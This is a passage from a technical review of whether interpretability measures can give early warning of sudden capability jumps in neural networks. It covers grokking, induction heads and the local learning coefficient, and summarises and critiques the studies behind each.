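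The maximum over 56 frequencies is the best answer to the hindsight objection, though it depends on curves that the paper doesn't include. Even if those curves look as described, researchers could define the measure only after reverse-engineering a network that had already acquired the ability. That requirement is reasonable for a task that people train networks on repeatedly, but it is a serious limitation for an ability that no earlier model has had.

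### Competition between two circuits

The three phases describe grokking but don't explain why training replaces a solution that already fits the training set. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the network develops both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and that training comes to favour the generalising one because it is more efficient. An efficient circuit produces large logits with small weights. Larger logits for the right answers reduce the loss even when accuracy is already perfect, while weight decay penalises large weights. Training can therefore keep improving the network after it fits the training set, by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

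Grokking then needs three ingredients: the network must have one circuit that generalises and one that doesn't, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and it must be learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by a strength that training could adjust. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so a strength that started small grew slowly at first, like the relevant weights in the idealised parity network. With all three ingredients, the simulation grokked. The test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables were learned at the same speed.

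The theory's predictions follow from how efficiency changes with the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already handles new examples and does not. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. The network should grok, given enough time, if its training set is larger than this, and should rely on memorisation if it is smaller. The strength of weight decay should affect how long grokking takes but not the critical size.

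Varma and colleagues checked the claim about efficiency by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that over 95% of their output came from the rotation algorithm. As expected, the size of the weights needed to produce a given logit grew with the training set in the memorising networks and stayed constant in the others.

The prediction that best supports the theory is ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on a small part of its original data, below the critical size, memorisation becomes the more efficient solution and the network should lose its ability to generalise. In the experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero when the remaining dataset was small enough. The drop was sharp as the researchers varied the size of the dataset, and it came at the same size regardless of the strength of weight decay.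 As far as Varma and colleagues know, nobody had reported this behaviour before.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" also tested for semi-grokking, a late rise to only middling test accuracy when the memorising and generalising circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it. Of 200 runs near the critical dataset size, at least 6 clearly ended in this state, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

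Those slow runs used between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs of the same modulo-113 task. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of all pairs did not grok, but it had about 2,550 pairs, more than any of the slow runs, so it probably would have grokked with longer training.

The theory helps predict whether a run can grok, but not when. Predicting the timing would require answers to questions that Varma and colleagues leave open. These include why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks, why generalising circuits develop slowly, and how the starting weights affect which circuit training finds. Their explanation also depends on weight decay, but they note that grokking sometimes occurs without it. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar built-in preference for efficient circuits.

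### Other explanations and later theory

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had explained grokking by the overall size of the weights rather than by circuits. As the weights get larger, training loss typically falls and then stays low (an L shape), while test loss falls and then rises again (a U shape). A network that starts with very large weights therefore fits its training set at once, but generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights to the middle range where test loss is low. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

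The sum of squared weights would be an ideal progress measure if weight size fully explained grokking, since anyone can compute it without knowing the task. It works well in Nanda and colleagues' main run, where it falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. In the grokking experiment by He and colleagues, which used 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2, the weights were still growing while the test loss dropped sharply. Weight decay dominated only after about step 10,000, when it slowly pushed test accuracy towards 100%. They agree with Nanda and colleagues that weight decay removes the unwanted frequencies, but they found that most of the improvement in test loss came before the weights began to shrink overall, so waiting for the weights to shrink would not have given early warning in their run.

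Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. Neither has the kind of circuits that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. They could also cause grokking by adding irrelevant dimensions to the data. They suggest that it may occur wherever a search for solutions balances error against complexity. Grokking in transformers could still come from competing circuits, but these results mean a late jump in test accuracy isn't by itself evidence of a hidden algorithm.

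Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge in their preprint *Beyond Progress Measures*. They argue that weight decay alone only spaces the network's internal representations of the numbers evenly, and that grokking also requires the training pairs to lie close enough to the test pairs. In their experiments modulo 97, a network trained on a random 30% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy. When they excluded every pair with both numbers from 0 to 60 from the training set, test accuracy never exceeded 57%. When they excluded every pair whose first number was 67 or less, it peaked below 8% and grokking disappeared. Runs like these would be a demanding test of any internal signal that tracks the effects of weight decay, because they all use weight decay but the network fully learns the task in only some of them.

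Gu and colleagues also propose a simpler progress measure that needs no frequencies. It is the average distance between the internal representations φ of neighbouring numbers:

MED = (1/*p*) · sum over *i* of ‖ φ(*i* + 1) − φ(*i*) ‖,

where *p* is the modulus. They present it as an improvement because it follows the test loss almost exactly, at four different moduli. For a warning, that is a defect, because it makes MED a concurrent signal. Their formal definition of a progress measure requires only that one can tell from its value whether the phenomenon is occurring, and the test loss itself would meet that requirement.

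A fixed alarm threshold for MED might not work across runs either. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.76 apart at frequency 14 and 1.98 apart at frequency 52 (calculated from the geometry, not a reported result), so the final MED value depends partly on which frequencies the network learns. In transformers with more layers, MED kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down.

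Earlier theory showed that waves can represent modular addition, but it assumed that waves were the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the waves from the training data by working out which statistics of the data enter the largest terms of the gradient and why these favour single frequencies. If this approach extended to other tasks, researchers could learn what to monitor from the data before any network had finished training, which would help address the hindsight objection. So far it covers only two-layer networks on modular addition.

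It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models, which make far fewer passes over their data. Barez and colleagues write that no study has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining. In a smaller experiment that suggests what would differ, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new sums at every step, so it almost never saw the same pair twice. Training and test loss coincided and there was no grokking, but the loss still fell in steps as the network learned each digit of the answer. When they limited the network to 700 sums, the gap between training and test loss returned. Sharp jumps therefore don't depend on memorisation, but the long lead in modular addition may, because memorised answers kept a working circuit from showing in the test score.

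## Induction heads, observed forming in language models

Language models' in-context learning also jumps sharply early in training, although the models read most of their training text only once. In-context learning is the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts without any change to the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked this jump to a circuit of two attention heads.

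### How the circuit works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. At each position, an attention head gives weights that add up to 1 to that position and all earlier ones. It then copies in information from each position in proportion to its weight. Each weight depends on how well a query computed at the current position matches a key computed at the position being weighted.

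Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat while the". The circuit predicts the next token in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next. The position of "cat" now also holds the information that "the" came just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "the" that matches any position whose preceding token was "the". Only "cat" fits, so the head puts most of its weight there.
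3. The induction head copies "cat" to the output, which raises its logit as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones. The steps need two layers because a head scores each pair of positions using only what those two positions contain. Without the previous-token head, the position of "cat" contains nothing about the token before it, so a standard one-layer transformer can't build the circuit.

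Induction circuits may work in more than one way. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the token after that position. A warning measure based on previous-token heads would miss this kind of circuit.

### One score for behaviour and one for the heads

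The in-context learning score measures behaviour. It is

loss at token 500 − loss at token 50,

averaged over many texts. The score is negative if the extra context helps. A drop of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms) means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

To compute a head's prefix-matching score, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy, such as Q F M Q F M. At the second Q, an induction head should attend to the first F, because F followed Q last time. The score is the average weight that the head puts on the correct position throughout the second copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can't base its predictions on ordinary word patterns. A true induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with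 more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but lowered that logit, so prefix matching alone would misclassify them as induction heads.

Unlike Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss, the prefix-matching score does not depend on the finished network, so researchers can calculate it for every head at every checkpoint during training. But they first had to reverse-engineer induction heads in a small trained model to know what to test for.

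### Two changes in the same window

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. In models with at least two layers, the benefit of context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in this window. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. For the small models, they put the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The one-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

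The predictions for individual tokens changed in ways consistent with the circuit. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of the circuit. They replaced the key at each position *j* with a mixture of its own key and the one before it:

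new key at *j* = *s* · (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) · (key at *j* − 1),

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1 for each head. The key for "cat" can then carry information about "the" without help from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models went through the jump too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The induction heads and the in-context learning moved together.

The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for the full-scale models, and they graded their overall case accordingly:

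| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with neuron layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, a common cause could explain the coincidence. The models may learn at this point to pass information between layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. The constant score after the jump also doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same. This is because the loss at token 50 keeps improving, and a further drop of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

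Later evidence has narrowed the claim. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, performs few-shot learning, in which the model continues a series of worked examples in the prompt. This doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured the loss at later tokens instead of performance on particular tasks. They did find individual induction heads doing more than literal copying. One head in the 40-layer model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. But a few such examples can't show how much of a large model's ability comes from these heads, and detecting that induction heads are forming may not help much in predicting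 when the model will become able to learn new tasks from examples.

### Why the finished circuit gives no warning

Researchers often cite induction heads as a case where interpretability explains a capability jump, and for small models it does. But the heads and the behaviour appear together, so a high prefix-matching score accompanies the jump rather than preceding it.

The checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can order the two changes. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, but had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, at doubling intervals. One of these came at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so most of the window falls between them.

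Aoyama and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score rose slightly earlier than the model's accuracy at completing repeated random sequences. But accuracy counts a prediction as correct only when the right token ranks first. The right token's average rank, which also measures behaviour, changed at around the same time as the prefix-matching score, so much of the apparent lead seems to come from how accuracy is scored.

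An earlier warning has to come from something that changes before the whole induction circuit works. One candidate is the previous-token head, which Howe tested as an alarm on checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Another is the local learning coefficient, which measures the geometry of the loss around the current weights and has been used to divide the training of a small language model into stages.

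### Three parts that have to form

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, worked out which parts of the circuit determine when the jump happens. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture from one of the same two classes, which the network had to label. Labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the network had to look them up in the context. Accuracy stalled at about 50%, because the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was correct. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%.

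The researchers used a method they call clamping. They fixed some activations at their ideal values from the first training step and let the network learn everything else. This shows how the remaining parts develop when the clamped ones already work.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Jump lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Jump with a similar shape |
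| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper jump, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth curve |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump: one carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the current item to that information, and one copies the answer to the output. They illustrate this with a simple model that multiplies three quantities. When each quantity is at 10% of its final strength, the product is at 0.1% of its final value. The product reaches 12.5% when each is at 50%, and 73% when each is at 90%. The idealised parity network starts slowly for the same reason.

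The second row of the table matters most for early warning. Researchers often use attention to the previous token as a progress measure for induction heads. But when Singh and colleagues gave a network perfect previous-token attention from the first step, it still went through a plateau and a jump of much the same shape as without it. This attention pattern can therefore be complete long before the jump.

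The part that delays the jump depends on the data. Adding classes of pictures postponed the jump by slowing the learning of matching, but not of copying. Adding labels also postponed it, by making copying much harder, while matching took no longer to learn. An observer who tracked only matching would have missed the delay caused by the extra labels. Predicting the timing would require following all three parts, or knowing in advance which would be slowest on a given dataset.

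Clamping can't serve as an early warning, because it changes the training run it is meant to explain. A subcircuit that develops smoothly when the others are already in place may still speed up abruptly in an ordinary run, where its growth depends on theirs. Singh and colleagues say it isn't clear how existing progress measures could have revealed the three subcircuits.

They also found that removing heads one at a time can make an important head look unimportant. Their network formed several induction heads that could stand in for one another. The strongest achieved 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the others together made up for it.

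### A simpler solution can delay the jump

A network can also stay on a plateau because it has found an easier strategy that partly works. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences of two or three symbols. For each sequence, a new random table set the probability of each next symbol given the current one. The best strategy is to count which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and a form of induction head can do this. A simpler strategy is to count how often each symbol occurs. In the sequence A B A B A B, the simpler count gives A and B equal chances of coming next, while the better one shows that A has followed B every time.

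The transformers first guessed uniformly, then quickly reached the loss of the simple strategy and stayed near it for a long time. A second rapid drop took them close to the best possible loss. To test whether learning the simple strategy first helped, Edelman and colleagues trained other transformers on sequences where overall symbol counts carried no information. These transformers learned the better strategy much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence, so the simple strategy apparently slowed learning.

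Their analysis of a simplified model suggests why. After one training step, the second layer starts moving towards the right solution, but the first layer mostly learns to favour the current position, which leads to simple counting. The first layer starts to favour the position one place back only at the second step, because its training signal depends on how far the second layer has developed. If real models learned in this order, the previous-token head would be one of the last parts to form and would give little lead time. But Edelman and colleagues say the evidence for this order is less clear in actual transformers.

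The same analysis predicts a strange side effect that might be more useful. Before the network reaches the right solution, its first layer should favour tokens an odd number of places back, although only the token one place back helps. Edelman and colleagues also found this pattern in their transformers, shortly before the second drop in the loss. An observer could see it in the weights without needing the finished network. However, the researchers set no alarm threshold and didn't measure how often the pattern appears in networks that never make the jump.

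### Predicting the date before training starts

Aoyama and colleagues took a different approach and tried to predict the formation of induction heads from the training settings alone. They combined their own networks of 50 to 350 million parameters with six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion, making 35 in total. For each, they found the step at which the best prefix-matching score began to climb. If *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence, their fitted formula is

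steps = e^13.263 / ( *B*^0.369 · *C*^0.616 ).

For the Pythia settings of *B* = 1,024 and *C* = 2,048, this gives about 410 steps, or 860 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference. If this pattern continues beyond 7 billion parameters, a developer could estimate when induction heads will form in a large model by training a small one with the same batch and context sizes, which takes less compute.

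The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by *B* and *C*, so these settings appear on both sides of the comparison. A better test fits the formula to 28 models and predicts the number of steps for the other seven. This gave R² values between 0.77 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

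Predictions for individual settings can still be well off. With batches of 128 and contexts of 1,024, the formula gives about 1,350 steps, but three runs by Aoyama and colleagues averaged about 970. With batches of 16 and contexts of 2,048, it gives 1,900 steps, but the runs averaged 2,900. (These comparisons are calculated from their published coefficients and averages.) Runs that differed only in random seed agreed to within a few percent at both settings, so chance doesn't explain the errors, and the formula must leave out something that affects the timing.

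The formula does even worse on the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which were trained on 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. It predicts the change at about 375 steps, or 390 million tokens, long before the observed window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these contexts are longer than any used to fit the formula and Olsson and colleagues dated the change differently. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues did so over only the first 1% of training, and the formula has no term for the learning rate.

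The formula also assumes that induction heads will form. They never did in networks with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues left these runs out of the fit. For *B* = 16 and *C* = 16, the formula would still predict that they form at about 38,000 steps. Short contexts also make the prefix-matching score harder to interpret, because a head with only four positions to attend to gives the right one a large weight by chance. With four-token contexts, a score must reach 0.72 to clearly exceed chance.

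To predict whether the heads form, the researchers turned to two statistics of the training text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, lead to the same next token as the first time, so reliability is 0.5. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 networks on text with different combinations of the two and fitted a boundary:

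reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378).

Above this line, induction heads generally form. If 10% of tokens are repeats, reliability has to be about 0.37, but if only 1% are, it has to be about 0.89. Near the line, other properties of the text also matter, such as whether a few tokens are much more common than the rest. In one group of artificial datasets, each token was drawn independently of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats. The prefix-matching measure showed no induction heads forming on these datasets, even with both statistics set to 0.9.

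Each formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings and data statistics, because it uses no measurements from inside the network. A developer can use the formulas to decide roughly when to save extra checkpoints, but not to check whether a particular run is ahead of schedule or has stalled because of a fault in training. They also required dozens of earlier networks in which researchers already knew what to look for.

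## The local learning coefficient as a signal of change

Researchers could define excluded loss and the prefix-matching score only after reverse-engineering a network that already had the ability. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of the loss around the current weights, and anyone with a checkpoint and some training data can estimate it without that step. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers the LLC as an alternative to the progress measures of Barak and Nanda and their colleagues because it can detect a change before anyone understands the mechanism, though researchers still have to work out what the change means.

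### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Take a set of weights at a minimum of the loss and choose a tolerance ε. Many nearby weights will have a loss within ε of the minimum, and together they fill some volume *V*(ε). Tightening the tolerance shrinks this volume, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast:

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ, as ε approaches zero.

Suppose a network has one weight *x* and its loss is *x*². The loss is at most ε when *x* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). The LLC is the exponent of ε, which here is 1/2. If the loss is *x*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only shrinks from 0.63 to 0.2. The loss with the lower LLC is flatter near its minimum, so more values of *x* do nearly as well as the best one.

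With two weights and a loss of *x*² + *y*², the region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1. Each weight that the loss constrains quadratically adds 1/2, so a standard statistical model with *d* parameters has an LLC of *d*/2. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. Neural networks have much of this redundancy. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Their LLC is therefore below *d*/2, and researchers use it as a measure of how many parameters effectively matter.

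The exact formula also contains a factor of log(1/ε) to the power *m* − 1, where *m* is the multiplicity, which is 1 in the examples above. For a loss of *x*²*y*², the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, the LLC is 1/2, and the multiplicity is 2.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. The LLC is the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance halves once. With an LLC of 5, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 32. With an LLC of 50, it divides the volume by about a million billion, so the weights must be specified far more precisely.

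Curvature is a more familiar measure of flatness than the LLC, but it misses some differences that the LLC captures. For example, *x*⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, just like a loss that ignores *x*, but its LLC is 1/4 rather than 0. Hoogland and colleagues found that, in one of their two models, curvature statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC showed.

### Estimating it from a checkpoint

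Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator by Lau, Furman and colleagues, which explores the surroundings of a checkpoint at random. A sampling program starts at the checkpoint's weights *w*\*. At every step it moves the weights slightly downhill in the loss, adds random noise, and pulls them back a little towards *w*\*. The estimate is

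λ̂ = *n*β · ( average loss at the weights visited − loss at *w*\* ),

where *n* is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If many directions leave the loss almost unchanged, the sampler can wander without raising it much, and the estimate is low.

The two one-weight examples show why this works. Without the pull, a sampler on the loss *x*² visits each *x* in proportion to exp(−*n*β*x*²), so the average loss is 1/(2*n*β) and the estimate is exactly 1/2. On *x*⁴, the average loss is 1/(4*n*β) and the estimate is 1/4.

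The pull changes the answer, however. If its strength is γ, the estimate for *x*² becomes *n*β/(2*n*β + γ). Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, use *n*β = 30 and γ = 5, which would give 0.46 instead of 0.5. With γ = 100 the estimate would be 0.19. (These values follow from the formula and are not reported results.)

A strong pull may still be necessary, because the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, but researchers apply the estimator throughout training. During training, the sampler can reach a lower loss than it started with, which would make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training as long as the pull is strong enough. The theory also assumes a loss built from independent examples, while a language model's loss combines predictions from overlapping stretches of the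 same text. Hoogland and colleagues checked whether this matters and found no significant difference.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to tell whether a checkpoint is at a minimum, and that during training it probably isn't. Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate. They still expect a component with a higher estimate to have a higher LLC.

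Models with a known LLC give some idea of the estimation error. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained linear networks with 100 inputs, a middle layer of *r* units, and 100 outputs. Theory gives these networks an LLC of 100*r* − 0.5*r*². The curve fitted to the estimates had terms of 87.3*r* and −0.429*r*², so it had the right shape but was about 13% too low.

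Estimates for polynomials also came out too low. Lakkapragada attributes this to the limited range of inputs, which he thinks lets different coefficients produce the same function. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. It is more likely that the coefficients of high powers are hard for the sampler to distinguish from weights with no effect, because high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are close to zero. The largest polynomials also had about 1,000 coefficients but only 500 data points, too few to determine them all.

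Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping the sampler settings fixed and comparing estimates with one another instead of relying on absolute values. A warning system therefore can't simply reuse an alarm threshold that was chosen with different sampler settings.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

The reason to expect the LLC to say something about jumps comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that introduced it. The theory concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights but divides its belief among all possible weights, and shifts it as data arrive. The share that goes to a region of similar weights depends on the region's free energy,

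*F* = *nL* + λ log *n* + smaller terms,

where *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the loss at the best point in the region. Shares are proportional to exp(−*F*), so the region with the lowest free energy gets almost everything. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Because *n* grows much faster than log *n*, accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 50. Ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies are equal when 0.05*n* = 45 log *n*, near *n* = 8,100.

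| Examples *n* | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 395.4 | Almost 0% |
| 8,000 | 844.9 | 849.4 | 1% |
| 8,100 | 855.0 | 855.0 | 50% |
| 8,200 | 865.1 | 860.6 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,495.2 | Almost 100% |

For the first 8,000 examples the learner relies almost entirely on A, and 200 examples later it has switched to B. This looks very much like a jump in capability, but in this simple case the theory itself implies that the LLC changes at the same time as the jump, not before it. The LLC of the dominant solution stays at 5 until the switch, then rises to 50 just as the loss halves.

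Forecasting the switch would require knowing B's loss and LLC before the learner had moved there. Small errors would also change the forecast. For example, estimating B's LLC as 55 instead of 50 would move the predicted switch from 8,100 examples to about 9,100. The calculation also leaves out smaller terms, and a difference of 10 between the two solutions' smaller terms would move the prediction by more than 200 examples.

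Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian learning in that it holds one set of weights at a time and changes them step by step. It may therefore take a long time to reach a solution that a Bayesian learner would already prefer, or never reach it. The *n* in the formula is the number of examples, not training steps. Hoogland and colleagues present the theory as an analogy that motivates their method and say that the general connection is not yet understood. They cite Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), who found that both Bayesian learning and gradient descent made rapid transitions in small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input. These transitions appeared as sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

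### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC while training two models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, and the other was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned a regression task. Each sequence in this task contained pairs of an input *x* and an output *y* related by a hidden linear rule. The rule changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to infer it from the earlier pairs in the sequence.

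They smoothed the LLC curve and treated plateaus, where it briefly stopped rising or falling, as boundaries between stages. They then searched each stage for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. The language model's stages are labelled LM and the regression model's LR.

| Stage | Training steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
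| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens and uses position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | None |
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | In-context learning appears |
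| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the final normalisation layer shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | The same changes continue and the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000 to the end | None |

Eight of the ten stages coincide with a recognisable change. This is good evidence that the LLC responds to real developments, especially since runs with other random seeds had similar stages. But the researchers looked for changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and a network changes in so many ways that a determined search of almost any interval might find something. They don't claim to have found every change, so LM5 and LR5 may contain developments that their tests missed.

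In several stages, the behaviour has an explanation but the change in the LLC does not. The LLC fell during LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that interactions between heads may be responsible. It also fell strikingly during LR3 and LR4. They think the shrinking weights explain part of this, since the output becomes insensitive to many parameters once a normalisation weight reaches zero. In the theory's standard example, a learner moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC, as in the switch from A to B. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but nobody has a full theoretical account of these stages.

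Someone watching the language model might have taken the fall in the LLC during LM3 as a warning, because in-context learning appeared in the next stage. The same rule would have failed on the regression model, where in-context learning appeared in LR2, before the LLC fell in LR3 and LR4. That fall came with a loss of robustness instead of a new ability.

The plateaus are also harder to use during training than the LLC itself. A plateau counts as a boundary because the curve moves on both sides of it, so an observer can't know that the previous stage has ended until the curve moves again.

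The earliest sign in the language model came from a different measurement, which showed that the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose during LM2. This means the earlier heads started writing information in a form that the later heads read. At that point, neither the model's outputs nor the future circuit's attention patterns had measurably changed. Prefix-matching scores for the induction heads didn't rise until LM4, at least 2,000 steps later.

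This was a hindsight measure, because Hoogland and colleagues followed heads that they already knew would form the circuit. The model has eight heads in each layer, so an observer could have monitored all 64 pairs across the two layers and raised an alarm when any pair began to compose. But such an alarm would have to distinguish this circuit from others that may also span both layers. Wang and colleagues found evidence of one in the same kind of model, which predicts common sequences of tokens.

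### Narrowing the measurement to one part or one kind of text

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number for the whole network, so it will miss small changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large developments, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages in the LLC curve. A narrow but dangerous skill might hardly affect the curve.

Wang and colleagues therefore refined the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined version lets the sampler change only one component, such as a single attention head. The data-refined version instead measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to estimate how much information one head holds about one kind of text.

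They applied both to a two-layer model of the kind Hoogland and colleagues studied. The weight-refined curves of the heads looked similar at first but diverged during training. A standard clustering program grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common sequences. In the second layer, heads with a high value tended to memorise more sequences, while those with a low value tended to follow a simple rule such as copying or matching brackets.

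The two induction heads ended training with almost the same weight-refined LLC. When the LLC was measured on code, one head had a clearly higher value, which suggested that it had specialised. Wang and colleagues then removed each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these predictions involved more punctuation and syntax, as expected.

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find the second circuit. They estimated the heads' LLCs on data generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple sequences. These estimates stayed close to the ordinary ones early in training and separated from them around LM3, when the two-layer model began to behave differently from a one-layer model. They interpret this as the heads losing some of their information about simple sequences to make room for more complex ones.

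The data-refined version seems well suited to warnings, because a developer could measure the LLC only on text that requires a hazardous skill. However, its definition assumes that small changes to the component's weights cannot reduce the loss on that text. This assumption is least likely to hold for a skill the model has not yet learned, since many small changes should improve it. The estimate would then be least reliable when a warning is needed. Wang and colleagues studied how heads specialise and did not test the measure as a forecast.

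*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses a related quantity called a susceptibility, which measures what happens to the prediction of one token when small changes to one component damage the model's overall performance. The susceptibility is negative if those changes make the token less probable, in which case the component probably supports the prediction, and positive if the token becomes more probable, in which case the component probably works against it.

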